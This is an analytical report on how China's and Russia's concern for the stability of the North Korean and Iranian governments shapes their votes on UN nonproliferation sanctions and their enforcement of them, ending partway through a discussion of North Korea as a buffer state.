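# Regime stability versus nonproliferation in Chinese and Russian sanctions policy

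## UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and the powers that can block them

Since 2006 the United Nations Security Council has used economic sanctions to press North Korea and Iran to halt work that can lead to nuclear weapons. China and Russia voted for all the main sanctions resolutions, from the first in 2006 to the last in 2017, and both have long said that neither North Korea nor Iran should have such weapons. But they have weakened the sanctions by cutting measures from draft resolutions before the vote, vetoing new measures, tolerating trade that the resolutions forbid and, since September 2025, denying that UN sanctions on Iran are in force.

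A common explanation is that Beijing and Moscow want two things and want one of them more. Nonproliferation is the aim of keeping further states from acquiring nuclear weapons, or of rolling back the programs of states that have begun. Regime stability is the survival of a state's present government. It is narrower than peace in the region, and narrower than the survival of the state: the Islamic Republic could fall and Iran would still be on the map. (In the phrase "sanctions regime" the word has a different sense, the whole body of UN measures against one country.)

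This report treats China and Russia as patrons and North Korea and Iran as client states, meaning weaker states that depend on a great power for trade, arms or diplomatic protection. Client states do not always obey their patrons. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006 over China's objections, and the Chinese foreign ministry publicly called the test brazen.

### How the Council imposes sanctions, and who carries them out

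The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of force, such as arms embargoes, trade bans and asset freezes. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry them out.

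A sanctions resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member's vote against is a veto, even if the other fourteen members vote in favor. Although the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, the Council has long let resolutions pass when permanent members abstain, and the International Court of Justice endorsed the practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore decline to support a measure without blocking it, as China and Russia did in 2011 when the Council authorized force in Libya.

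Much of the veto's effect comes before a vote, during drafting. In September 2017 the United States circulated a draft resolution that would have cut off North Korea's oil supply. China and Russia would not accept it, and Resolution 2375, which passed unanimously, limited the supply instead.

The veto does not apply to procedural questions. In June 2026 Russia challenged the Council's right to hold a meeting on the Iran sanctions and asked for a vote. China and Russia voted against holding it and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The meeting went ahead, though either country could still have vetoed any new measure that resulted.

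Sanctions committees manage the sanctions day to day. Each committee includes all fifteen Council members, keeps the list of sanctioned people and firms, and rules on requests for exemptions. It decides by consensus, so a single member can hold up a listing. A panel of experts, a small UN team, usually supports the committee by investigating and reporting violations, tracing ships, front companies and bank accounts. A panel's mandate expires unless the Council renews it, so a permanent member can end a panel by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did with the North Korea panel in 2024.

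A sanctions committee can also exist without doing much. The UN restored the Iran committee in September 2025, but The National reported that a year later it had no chair or panel of experts. At the June meeting, the US representative complained that two Council members were obstructing delivery of the committee's 90-day report. Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat do the reporting until the dispute ended.

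The UN has no customs service, coast guard or power over banks, so each government has to write sanctions into its own law and enforce them at its own ports, border crossings and banks. A ban on North Korean coal works if Chinese port officials turn the coal away. North Korea has land borders with three countries, and two of them, China and Russia, hold Security Council vetoes. Iran has no land border with either, but Chinese refineries bought most of its exported oil in the years before the 2026 war, so much of the pressure on Iran depends on enforcement at Chinese ports.

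A patron can thus use its vote to limit what sanctions require of all states, and it can limit their effect on its client by enforcing them loosely at its own border. A veto is public, and since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each one. Lax border enforcement is less visible and triggers no such debate. The United States tries to close this gap with secondary sanctions, which penalize firms or banks in third countries that do business with a sanctioned state. These rely on American law and the importance of the dollar, and the Council has no part in them.

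### The two sanctions regimes

UN sanctions on North Korea began with Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted five days after the 2006 nuclear test. It banned trade in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, barred the sale of luxury goods to the country, and set up the sanctions committee. For the next ten years the Council mostly kept to that approach, adding names to the sanctions list and tightening cargo inspections. In 2016 and 2017, as North Korea tested larger bombs and longer-range missiles, the Council targeted the economy as a whole, including coal, iron, seafood, textiles, and the wages of North Koreans working abroad. Resolution 2397, of December 2017, limited imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year and required governments to send North Korean workers home within two years. The Council has added no sanctions since then, and China and Russia vetoed the next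 attempt in 2022.

Iran's case reached the Council through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections under the treaty's safeguards. In 2006 the agency's Board of Governors reported Iran to the Council for failing to cooperate with an inquiry into undeclared work. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes how the Council first ordered Iran to stop certain activities, then imposed sanctions when it did not. Resolution 1737, of December 2006, banned trade in goods for enriching uranium and for nuclear-capable missiles. Resolution 1929, of June 2010, added an embargo on heavy weapons and a panel of experts. These measures were never as broad as the later ones on North Korea. The Council did not ban Iran's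 oil exports; the oil sanctions that hurt Iran came from the United States and the European Union.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear program and to monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and lifted the UN sanctions. It also included a "snapback" procedure that would restore the sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. Two attempts to extend the relief failed in the Council, and the UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have returned on 27 September 2025.

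China and Russia hold that the snapback never took effect and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. At a Council meeting in September 2026, the British ambassador said that every UN member had to apply the restored resolutions, including the arms embargo. Russia's envoy, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", according to The National. Russian officials run Russia's ports, so enforcing the embargo there depends on a government that does not consider it in force.

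### Where the two nuclear programs stand in late 2026

North Korea has nuclear weapons and is building more. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks weapons worldwide, lists it among nine nuclear-armed states. Estimates of the size of its arsenal vary widely. In August 2026 President Trump put it at 57 weapons. A day later, South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual range was 80 to 120, then explained that he had taken the figure from a private research institute (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). Such estimates can differ because some analysts count assembled warheads and others count the weapons that could be made from a stock of uranium and plutonium.

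North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency has since monitored the country by satellite. On 18 November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, described a new extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. Construction was under way by mid-September and the exterior was finished by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Experts believe that North Korea also enriches uranium at Kangson and Kusong. A week after Grossi spoke, state media reported that Kim Jong Un had toured the country's warheads. In *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, Panda (2026) judges this to be his most significant warhead inspection since 2023. Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, has called the country's nuclear status "absolute".

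Iran has no known nuclear weapon and says it does not want one, but its enriched uranium worries inspectors. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb takes about 90 percent. Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is most of the work of reaching 90. The IAEA's last estimate of that stock was 440.9 kilograms. It dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency can no longer say how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock would be enough for about ten.

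On that same day in June 2025, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law its parliament had passed, and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, and ended in June with a memorandum between Washington and Tehran. WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that, under the draft US officials read to reporters, Iran would at a minimum dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently lifting them.

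The talks that were to follow have stalled. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and the IAEA issued its report the next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Inspectors believe that Iran keeps its most enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance. The agency is also looking for an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the morning the bombing started and have never seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

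Nonproliferation therefore means different things in the two cases. Outside powers could still prevent Iran from building a first bomb, but they would have to persuade or force North Korea's government to hand over dozens.

### What Beijing means by denuclearization

China's stated goal is the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, and it has consistently refused to reduce that goal to a demand that the North alone disarm. American, South Korean and Japanese officials generally use "denuclearization" to mean the removal of the North's weapons. China also uses it to cover the US promise to defend South Korea with nuclear weapons if necessary, visits by American bombers and submarines that can carry them, and the growing calls in South Korea for a bomb of its own (Brookings, *China is confronting new realities on the Korean Peninsula*, 2026).

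A Chinese official can therefore sincerely endorse denuclearization and still reject most of what Washington proposes under that name, so the endorsement is weak evidence of how hard China would push Pyongyang. Russia has moved further. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in 2024 that Moscow considered the denuclearization of North Korea a closed issue. But Russia voted for every sanctions resolution up to 2017, and those resolutions still bind it.

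### In what sense the two countries are clients

China and Russia have both promised to defend North Korea. Under the 1961 treaty between China and North Korea, if another state attacks either country, the other must immediately provide military and other help by all means at its disposal. The treaty that Kim and Vladimir Putin signed in June 2024 contains a similar clause, but it refers to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and to the laws of both countries, which leaves each some room to decide what help it owes. North Korea sent troops to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region in late 2024 and later cited the treaty to justify this.

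Iran has partnership agreements with China and Russia, but neither country has promised to defend it. Iran signed a 25-year cooperation agreement with China in 2021 and a treaty with Russia in January 2025. If either Iran or Russia is attacked, the treaty requires the other only not to help the attacker. Neither agreement obliged China or Russia to fight for Iran in 2025 or 2026. "Client" therefore fits Iran more loosely than North Korea, and the description rests mainly on trade, arms and votes.

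When the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, China and Russia voted in favor, and they later voted for sanctions. When the board reported Iran again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, China and Russia voted against, along with Niger. They said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis, and the Arms Control Association thinks Council action is unlikely because of their opposition. By then Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites for more than a year, and nobody outside the country could account for its uranium. These events raise the question of why China and Russia, if they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, protect the governments that seek them.

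## What it means to rank stability above nonproliferation

Analysts who say Beijing and Moscow rank stability above nonproliferation rarely specify by how much, and the difference matters to anyone trying to change Chinese or Russian policy.

Under an absolute ranking, no gain in nonproliferation justifies any risk that the client's government will collapse. A patron with this ranking may still support sanctions, but only those it believes harmless to the government, such as a ban on missile parts. Under a weighted ranking, stability counts for more than nonproliferation, perhaps several times more, but a big enough gain in nonproliferation can outweigh a small enough risk of collapse. Other governments can bargain with a patron with a weighted ranking by offering it more or by designing measures that endanger the client less.

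The order of a government's aims does not show whether the ranking is absolute. In *China and the Prospects of Denuclearization of North Korea*, Wang (2018) puts the Communist Party's hold on power first among Beijing's aims, followed by resisting and replacing American power in East Asia, then the status quo in Korea, and then, "perhaps", denuclearization. Although this ranking looks absolute, Wang also writes that, for the Chinese, abandoning North Korea is a matter of "right price and right timing", and expects Beijing to get serious about denuclearization if North Korea's nuclear weapons start to damage the Party itself.

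China's votes also suggest a weighted ranking. In *双重挑战下的中国对朝政策调整*, a 2016 article on China's changing North Korea policy, Sun Ru, a scholar at a Chinese state think tank, recalls that Beijing long opposed including ordinary trade in UN sanctions. It gave way in March 2016 with Resolution 2270, which restricted North Korea's mineral exports. Sun wants China to enforce that resolution firmly, but concedes that repeated rounds of sanctions raise the risk that North Korea will collapse. Nobody with an absolute ranking could hold both views. China's votes could still fit an absolute ranking if its leaders thought the actual risk was nil, but that is hard to believe of the 2017 measures, which cut off most of North Korea's legal export income.

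### What China says it wants

Officials announce a government's stated priorities, and outsiders infer its revealed priorities from what it does when two aims conflict. China states its priorities for Korea in a six-character formula, 不战、不乱、无核 (no war, no instability, no nukes).

In *Hearing on China's Relations with North Korea*, her 2014 testimony to a US congressional commission, Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt interprets the three aims as a ranking, with peace first, stability second and disarmament third. She adds that Chinese experts also see them as steps, with peace making stability possible and stability making disarmament possible. If they are steps, China never has to choose between them. But Crisis Group's *Fire on the City Gate* (2013) found that Beijing had set no deadline for disarmament. A government that waits indefinitely for the right conditions will act for years much like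 one that does not care about disarmament.

Analysts also disagree about which goal China puts first. Chen Qi's *Mitigating Tensions on the Korean Peninsula* (2013), a Q&A for the Carnegie Endowment's Beijing center, ranks the stability of the North Korean regime and society first, preventing war second and denuclearization third. It concludes that Beijing had tolerated the nuclear tests for this reason. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Talks to China about North Korea, But Does Not Listen*, written during the 2017 crisis, names peace as China's top priority.

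If China values peace more than the survival of the North Korean regime, it would pressure Kim Jong Un when an American attack looks likely, even at some risk to his rule. Otherwise it would hesitate. Wang thinks Beijing cooperated on sanctions in mid-2017 partly to forestall an attack. *A Plum for a Peach?* (2026) doubts that fear of American strikes explains Chinese policy since 1993. It notes that China did more to restrain Pyongyang in the 2000s than in 1993–94, although the United States came closer to war in the earlier crisis.

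The formula does not clearly rule out an orderly change of leader in Pyongyang, because *luan* means disorder in general. Sun states more explicitly that China will not abandon North Korea, pursue regime change, use force or take sides.

Chinese leaders have changed the order in which they list denuclearization and stability. Xi Jinping mentioned denuclearization before peace and stability when he received an envoy from Kim in May 2013, three months after North Korea's third nuclear test, and again in June, when he met President Obama at Sunnylands in California. Sun describes this as a real change in priorities, meant to end any hope in Pyongyang that China would accept the bomb. But according to 38 North's *China's North Korea Policy* (2013), Chinese experts started to backpedal as soon as Xi had spoken, and government analysts insisted that nothing had changed. Liu Yunshan, then China's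 fifth-ranked official, put stability first again on a visit to Pyongyang in October 2015, as Andrea Chen reported in *China shifts focus in North Korea to regional stability*.

Five months after Liu's statement, China voted for Resolution 2270, at that time the toughest sanctions the Council had imposed on North Korea. Anyone relying on the statement's word order would have expected China to go easier on the country.

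Dropping the word "denuclearization" from official statements may mean more than moving it within them. China's account of the Xi–Kim summit in September 2025 was the first from any of their summits to omit it, according to *A Plum for a Peach?* A Chinese white paper on nonproliferation that November also omitted it, as did China's account of Xi's state visit to North Korea in June 2026. Brookings interprets the new position as "stabilization first, then denuclearization later", with denuclearization kept as a long-term principle.

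China still objects to nuclear weapons elsewhere. Jamestown's *Xi Sees Kim's Warheads as Leverage Over U.S. Allies* describes a 2026 Chinese document that did not mention North Korea's nuclear program but condemned Japanese officials for saying Japan should have nuclear weapons. Beijing's interest in nonproliferation therefore seems to depend on who would get the bomb, and the low priority it gives to disarming North Korea need not extend to nonproliferation in general.

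### Four explanations for the same restraint

A government's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its aims, so restraint alone does not show that it ranks stability above nonproliferation. Analysts have offered four explanations for China's reluctance to press North Korea harder, and more than one may be true.

On the simplest reading, China minds the weapons less than the likely results of trying to remove them. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told the commission that Beijing could more easily tolerate a nuclear North Korea on its side than war or collapse, partly because it did not see the weapons as a threat directed at China. *The United States and its allies need to understand China's North Korea policy* (Mibae, 2018) lists Beijing's main worries as a refugee crisis, a larger US military presence, blame and possible punishment from Washington, economic harm to China's northeast, and nuclear accidents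 or the effects of tests on Chinese territory. Only the accidents and tests come from the weapons program itself, while the other worries concern what outsiders might do about it.

Chinese officials may instead want North Korea disarmed but think that sanctions cannot do it. Chen Qi argued that earlier sanctions had only strengthened North Korea's will to resist. Sun considers forced disarmament almost impossible because the North Korean government has tied its survival to the bomb. Sun also cites an argument that North Korea would adopt a more aggressive nuclear strategy if it no longer trusted China. If so, pressure could make the nuclear danger worse. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, writes in *朝核问题的历史演进与前景展望* (2017), an essay on the history of the dispute, that China does not hold the key to the problem. In her account, a solution depends on addressing North Korea's security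 demands, which Washington will not consider. Wang adds that China could probably use its leverage only once, since North Korea might align with the United States if Beijing cut it off. According to a SIPRI essay by Mathieu Duchâtel and Phillip Schell, the mainstream view among Chinese strategists in 2013 was that economic engagement could itself help bring about disarmament.

A third possibility is that China wants others to bear the burden of solving the problem. Chinese analysts told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that whoever ties the knot must untie it, meaning that Washington should offer diplomatic relations, a peace treaty and an end to sanctions. A 2010 Chinese article quoted by Wang argued that the North Korean bomb threatened the United States far more than China. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) expected Beijing to continue keeping Washington preoccupied while dissuading it from extreme responses.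 Sun, by contrast, accuses Washington of trying to shift the burden to China, which would have to pay for a settlement and live with the consequences of a collapse.

China may instead object to sanctions themselves, or to American leadership of them. Both the Soviet Union and the United States have sanctioned China, and Kleine-Ahlbrandt traces part of its dislike of sanctions to that experience. Sun argues that if China forced North Korea to disarm, it would be taking risks for the benefit of Washington and Seoul, and that no neighbor would rely on China for security afterwards.

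These explanations lead to different expectations about when a patron will press its client and when it will hold back.

| Why the patron holds back | When it should press harder | What would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation ranks lower | When the client's government looks secure | Equal pressure on secure and shaky governments |
| It thinks sanctions do not work | When earlier sanctions have won concessions | Heavy use of sanctions with equally poor prospects |
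| It wants others to pay | When others stop paying | Resistance to measures that cost it little |
| It opposes sanctions or US leadership | When the measures are not sanctions, or the US is not leading | Sanctions of its own, or votes for US drafts |

The view that China ranks stability above nonproliferation has some direct support. Song and Lee studied China's responses to serious North Korean provocations and found that, when American military intervention was unlikely, China was soft on North Korea if it was unstable and hard on it if it was stable. If China simply didn't believe in sanctions, its response would not vary with North Korea's stability. The years from 2009 to 2012 fit this pattern well. While Kim Jong Il was handing power to his son, China tempered its response to a nuclear test and blocked international condemnation of two attacks on South Korea. But there are few such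 episodes, and outsiders have to guess how stable Beijing thought North Korea was at the time.

It is harder to test whether doubts about sanctions are sincere, because an official who does not want to press North Korea has every reason to say that pressure would fail. Even private remarks may not help. Chinese officials privately told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that there was not much Beijing was willing or able to do about the weapons, which leaves open whether it was unwilling or unable. An internal Chinese assessment of the chance of success, written before a decision, would be better evidence. It would also help to see how China responded if a round of sanctions visibly won a concession. If China then pressed harder, its earlier doubts were probably sincere.

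A wish to leave the expense of sanctions to others does not by itself explain China's policy. A government that wanted only to save money would have welcomed the separate American, South Korean and Japanese sanctions of 2016, but Sun objects to them as part of a campaign that raised the risk of war and unrest. In 2013 China also opposed UN sanctions on North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, although Kleine-Ahlbrandt reports that the bank's accounts in China were probably empty. The burden Beijing most clearly wants Washington to carry is making concessions to Pyongyang.

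### The THAAD retaliation

If China objected to sanctions on principle, it would not use them itself. Its dispute with South Korea in 2016 and 2017 is a test of this. On 8 July 2016 Washington and Seoul announced that South Korea would host THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. They said it was a response to North Korea's missiles. Beijing objected that the system's radar could detect activity deep inside China.

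That month the Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis arguing that China could not punish South Korea without damaging its own interests. By Sun's figures, China's trade with South Korea in 2013 was $274.2 billion, about forty times its trade with the North.

China's tourism authorities nevertheless ordered travel agencies in Beijing to stop selling group tours to South Korea, then extended the ban to the whole country, according to Prospect. Between March and October 2017, more than 60 percent fewer Chinese visitors came than in the same months of 2016. Quartz cites an estimate by the South Korean parliament's budget office that the boycott cost the tourism industry 7.5 trillion won, or about $6.8 billion. Yicai Global's *China's Anti-THAAD Campaign Cost South Korea Almost USD7 Billion* reported the office's warning that the true loss might be smaller, because more visitors were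 coming from the Americas and the rest of Asia.

The South Korean conglomerate Lotte suffered most. It had provided the land for the missile battery in a swap with the defense ministry, and it relied on China for about a quarter of its overseas sales. Chinese authorities shut dozens of its supermarkets, citing safety. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN later reported in *S. Korean businesses look to recover from Chinese THAAD boycott* that 87 of 99 stores had closed and that Lotte had lost an estimated one trillion won.

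Beijing denied that any of this was political retaliation, and some of it may not have been. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* distinguishes apparently coordinated action by the Chinese authorities from other disruption. For instance, the customs officers who held up a shipment of electronic bidets were not necessarily following orders from Beijing. The study places the treatment of Lotte firmly in the coordinated category.

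So China has no principled objection to economic coercion. Its votes for so many American-drafted resolutions on North Korea also make it hard to argue that it objects to formal sanctions under American leadership. *Sanctions with Chinese Characteristics* (Poh 2021) finds that China was relatively restrained in its use of economic coercion until March 2018, and attributes this more narrowly to China's own rhetoric. A government that has condemned sanctions for decades cannot easily impose them openly. That would explain the denials, and why China used safety inspections where another country might have published a list of banned firms.

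The dispute also suggests that Chinese officials believe economic pressure can achieve something, if only as a warning to other countries. Seoul kept THAAD, and by November 2017 the two governments had agreed to restore normal economic relations, but Stangarone (2018) found in January that China still restricted online sales of tours and barred groups from Lotte's duty-free shops.

Chinese leaders could still believe that the economic pressure they used on South Korea would fail against North Korea. North Korea is being asked to give up what its leaders regard as the guarantee of their survival, a much larger demand than the removal of one missile battery from South Korea. Pressure on South Korea also carried less risk for China, because a boycott of Korean supermarkets was not going to bring down the South Korean state or send refugees across the Yalu River. China's free use of economic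 pressure in that case fits the view that fear of collapse restrains it elsewhere.

### The pressure ceiling in numbers

A patron's pressure ceiling is the most pressure it will put on a client before the risks to itself outweigh the gain. According to the Cato Institute, China had tightened enforcement no further than North Korea could bear. A Chinese analyst told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that China always made sure the North had enough to survive, but not enough to be comfortable. Chinese officials said that when China did cut food or fuel deliveries, the cuts were small and easy to reverse. The UN resolution limiting North Korea's oil imports formalizes such a ceiling by setting the limit well above zero.

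An invented example shows how such a ceiling arises. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about China. Suppose a patron chooses a level of pressure, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete cutoff). The chance that the client gives way is 0.3s, so it rises in step with the pressure. The chance that the client's government collapses is 0.2s², which is tiny at first and then climbs quickly. N is the value of disarmament to the patron, C is the cost of a collapse, and T is the trade it would lose at full pressure. Then:

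payoff = N × 0.3s − C × 0.2s² − T × s

If N is 10, C is 50 and T is 1, the patron has a weighted ranking, since a collapse would hurt it five times as much as disarmament would benefit it. Its payoff reduces to 2s − 10s², which is highest when s is 0.1. More pressure than that adds more risk than benefit, and beyond 0.2 the patron would do better to apply none. A distant power might value disarmament just as much but have no border with the client and no trade to lose, so that C is 5 and T is 0. Its payoff keeps rising until s reaches 1.

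| | N | C | T | Best s | Chance client gives way | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 3% | 0.2% |
| Patron, with N doubled | 20 | 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 7.5% | 1.25% |
| Distant power | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 20% |

The patron and the distant power value disarmament equally, but the distant power chooses ten times as much pressure. If the patron valued disarmament twice as much, its choice would rise only to 0.25. An absolute ranking of stability above nonproliferation is the extreme case, in which C grows without limit and the best s shrinks toward zero, whatever the value of N.

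The example also shows why restraint is poor evidence that a patron gives nonproliferation a low priority. The patron's choice depends on N multiplied by the chance of success. If N were 20 but the patron thought sanctions half as likely to work, it would again choose 0.1. An observer who saw only the pressure could not tell whether the patron cared little about nonproliferation or doubted that sanctions would work.

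Real clients may not respond to pressure so smoothly. Suppose this one never gives way when s is below 0.5, and that the odds from 0.5 upward are as before. At 0.5, the original patron gains 1.5 from the 15 percent chance of success but loses 2.5 from the 5 percent chance of collapse and 0.5 in trade, for a total of −1.5. Higher pressure is worse still, and lower pressure brings losses with no chance of success, so the patron applies none. A client that knows this can hold out. Even if N doubled, the patron would only break even at 0.5.

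A concession on some other issue could change the result. With these numbers, any concession worth more than 1.5 to the patron would make a pressure of 0.5 worthwhile. *A Plum for a Peach?* argues that Taiwan has been such an issue for China, which has restrained North Korea when Washington reassured it about Taiwan and has tolerated or shielded the North when it felt threatened there. If so, Beijing will accept some risk to the North Korean government in return for reassurance about Taiwan, rather than for the sake of nonproliferation. An important exception is the period from 2009 to 2012, when China was soft on Pyongyang even though American reassurance was high. The article explains this by Beijing's wish for a stable succession in North Korea, which apparently outweighed the bargain over Taiwan.

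The example leaves out the differences between kinds of pressure. A ban on missile parts carries far less risk of collapse than a ban on fuel. Kleine-Ahlbrandt describes a Chinese preference for "acupuncture", cutting trade of military use while investing more in roads and mines. The patron's choice to apply a little pressure also depends on the assumption that the risk of collapse starts low and rises faster as pressure increases. If the risk were 0.2s, the original patron would apply no pressure.

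The example has one patron making one decision. In reality, other countries also apply pressure, a second patron may supply what the first withholds, and a client that has survived one cutoff may never trust its patron again. China's army, foreign ministry and Party officials also deal with North Korea separately and view it differently, so China is not a single decision-maker.

The 0.3 and the 0.2 are also fixed, when in practice both depend on how much the client needs the patron. A patron that supplies nearly all of a client's fuel appears to have leverage, but it could also bring the client down by accident. *A Plum for a Peach?* argues that North Korea's growing dependence has made Beijing more afraid to withdraw help. Nobody in Beijing knows the true risk of collapse, and the client has good reason to exaggerate it, because a patron is less likely to put pressure on a government that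 looks fragile.

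## North Korea as a buffer between China and US forces

The oldest explanation of why China fears a North Korean collapse is geographical. A buffer state is one whose existence keeps a rival's forces away from a great power's border, and North Korea lies between China and about 28,500 American troops in South Korea. Stated in full, the buffer argument has four premises:

1. If the North Korean government fell, South Korea would probably absorb the North.
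2. The unified Korea would keep its alliance with the United States.
3. American troops, or at least American radars and listening posts, would then move toward the Yalu River, which forms much of China's border with Korea.
4. That would harm China more than a nuclear-armed North Korea does.

Each of the first three matters only if the ones before it hold. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance would put the chance of American forces near the Yalu after a collapse at about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). That could still be enough to restrain Beijing if the harm would be large.

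### The Korean War

American troops have approached the Yalu once, in the autumn of 1950. North Korea had invaded the South that June, and two days later President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait to deter a Chinese Communist attack on Taiwan. According to Li, in *China's War for Korea*, Mao Zedong compared the American presence in Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam to three knives pointed at China's head, waist and feet, and considered Korea the most urgent. When UN forces under American command pushed into the North, Mao chose to fight them there rather than wait for them in Manchuria. His generals thought this made sense because China would survive even a defeat in Korea.

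The first Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River into Korea on 19 October 1950, and nearly 3 million men had served by the armistice of July 1953. Li gives 152,000 Chinese dead, among them Mao's son, and more than a million casualties including the sick. China Daily (2010) reported a higher official count of 183,108 registered dead. One Chinese army group, which had expected to invade Taiwan, went to Korea in canvas shoes and lost 40,000 men in three weeks. Military spending was 33 to 43 percent of the government's budget each year from 1950 to 1953.

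The Korean War ended close to the line where it had begun. Mao counted it as a victory because the North Korean government had survived and the Americans had not reached China, though some Chinese historians now call his decision to intervene a gross miscalculation. China suffered enormous losses to keep American forces off its border. But those forces were advancing in wartime, and in 1950 an army had to come close to a border to threaten much of the territory behind it.

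### Would Seoul take over and keep the Americans?

South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, and no other government has both such a claim and the money to rebuild the North. But the North Korean state might survive the fall of Kim Jong Un if a general or a rival faction replaced him, perhaps with Chinese help. *China's Views on the Unification of the Korean Peninsula and US-China Relations* (Pollack, 2014) describes the North as determined to resist absorption by China or the South. Beijing could also send troops across the border, so whether Seoul took over the North would depend partly on what China did.

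Beijing may worry more about an increase in American troops on the Korean peninsula than about unification. For *Chinese Views on Korean Unification*, published by the Honolulu think tank Pacific Forum, York and Ze (2025) asked 18 Chinese experts how the Chinese government would view various events. Fourteen said Beijing would see unification as progress or as crucial, three said it would be unwelcome, and none called it a threat to national security. But 16 said Beijing would see more American troops on the peninsula as such a threat. The sample is small, and many scholars refused to take part. The question also didn't specify how Korea would unify, so some respondents may have pictured a slow, negotiated process instead of a collapse.

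Chinese scholars disagree about whether the US-South Korean alliance would outlast the division of Korea. In the literature that York and Ze review, Jin Qiangyi of Yanbian University argues that unification would remove the reason for keeping American troops in Korea, which is to deter the North. Gong Keyu, a Shanghai researcher, expects unification led by Seoul to increase American influence. Germany's experience supports Gong's view, since the country stayed in NATO after unifying in 1990, even once the Soviet threat had disappeared. A unified Korea would also have reasons to keep a distant ally, because it would share a long border with China, which is much larger, and the two countries dispute the history of an ancient kingdom that straddled that border.

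The American military role in South Korea could still shrink. President Lee Jae-myung wants South Korea to take over wartime command of its own troops from the United States by 2030, and in 2025 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a partial troop withdrawal. Hu Jintao, then China's president, hinted at the outcome China would like in 2005, when he told South Korea's parliament that China would support a reunified Korea as a "peaceful independent nation". Pollack points out that Hu did not say whether a country with American bases would count as independent. Zhang Liangui, a Korea specialist at the Communist Party's Central Party School, has said more directly that Chinese support for unification would depend on American troop reductions.

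### Would American forces move toward the Yalu?

An alliance with a unified Korea would not require American bases in the north. Pollack dismisses the idea of US forces on the Yalu as irrelevant to modern defense strategy, even if China and the United States were hostile. The treaty on German unification barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany, and a Korean settlement could do the same north of the 38th parallel.

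Beijing might not trust such a promise. One expert in the 2025 survey cited Ukraine as proof that Washington tempts countries toward NATO and then withdraws when things go badly. The limits on troops in eastern Germany have held, but NATO expanded into the countries beyond it. Similar expansion is not a concern in Korea, because the countries beyond it are China and Russia.

A temporary American advance into North Korea is more plausible than permanent bases there, because someone would have to secure the North's nuclear weapons. In a 2017 article that Pacific Forum republished as *Time to prepare for the worst in North Korea*, Peking University professor Jia Qingguo wrote that China might accept American forces doing this, since it would prevent the weapons from spreading. But he thought China would probably object to their crossing the 38th parallel, hundreds of kilometers south of the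 Chinese border on the Yalu, and might prefer to send its own troops.

Surveillance equipment could also move north without a large force. China reacted strongly to THAAD, so it would presumably object even more to an American radar near its border. This makes the third premise more plausible for radars and listening posts than for infantry divisions.

### Asset or liability

Chinese critics of the alliance with North Korea have mostly disputed the fourth premise, that losing the buffer would be worse than tolerating the North's nuclear weapons. After the first nuclear test, *Coping with a Nuclear North Korea* (Zhang, 2006) called China the biggest loser from those weapons.

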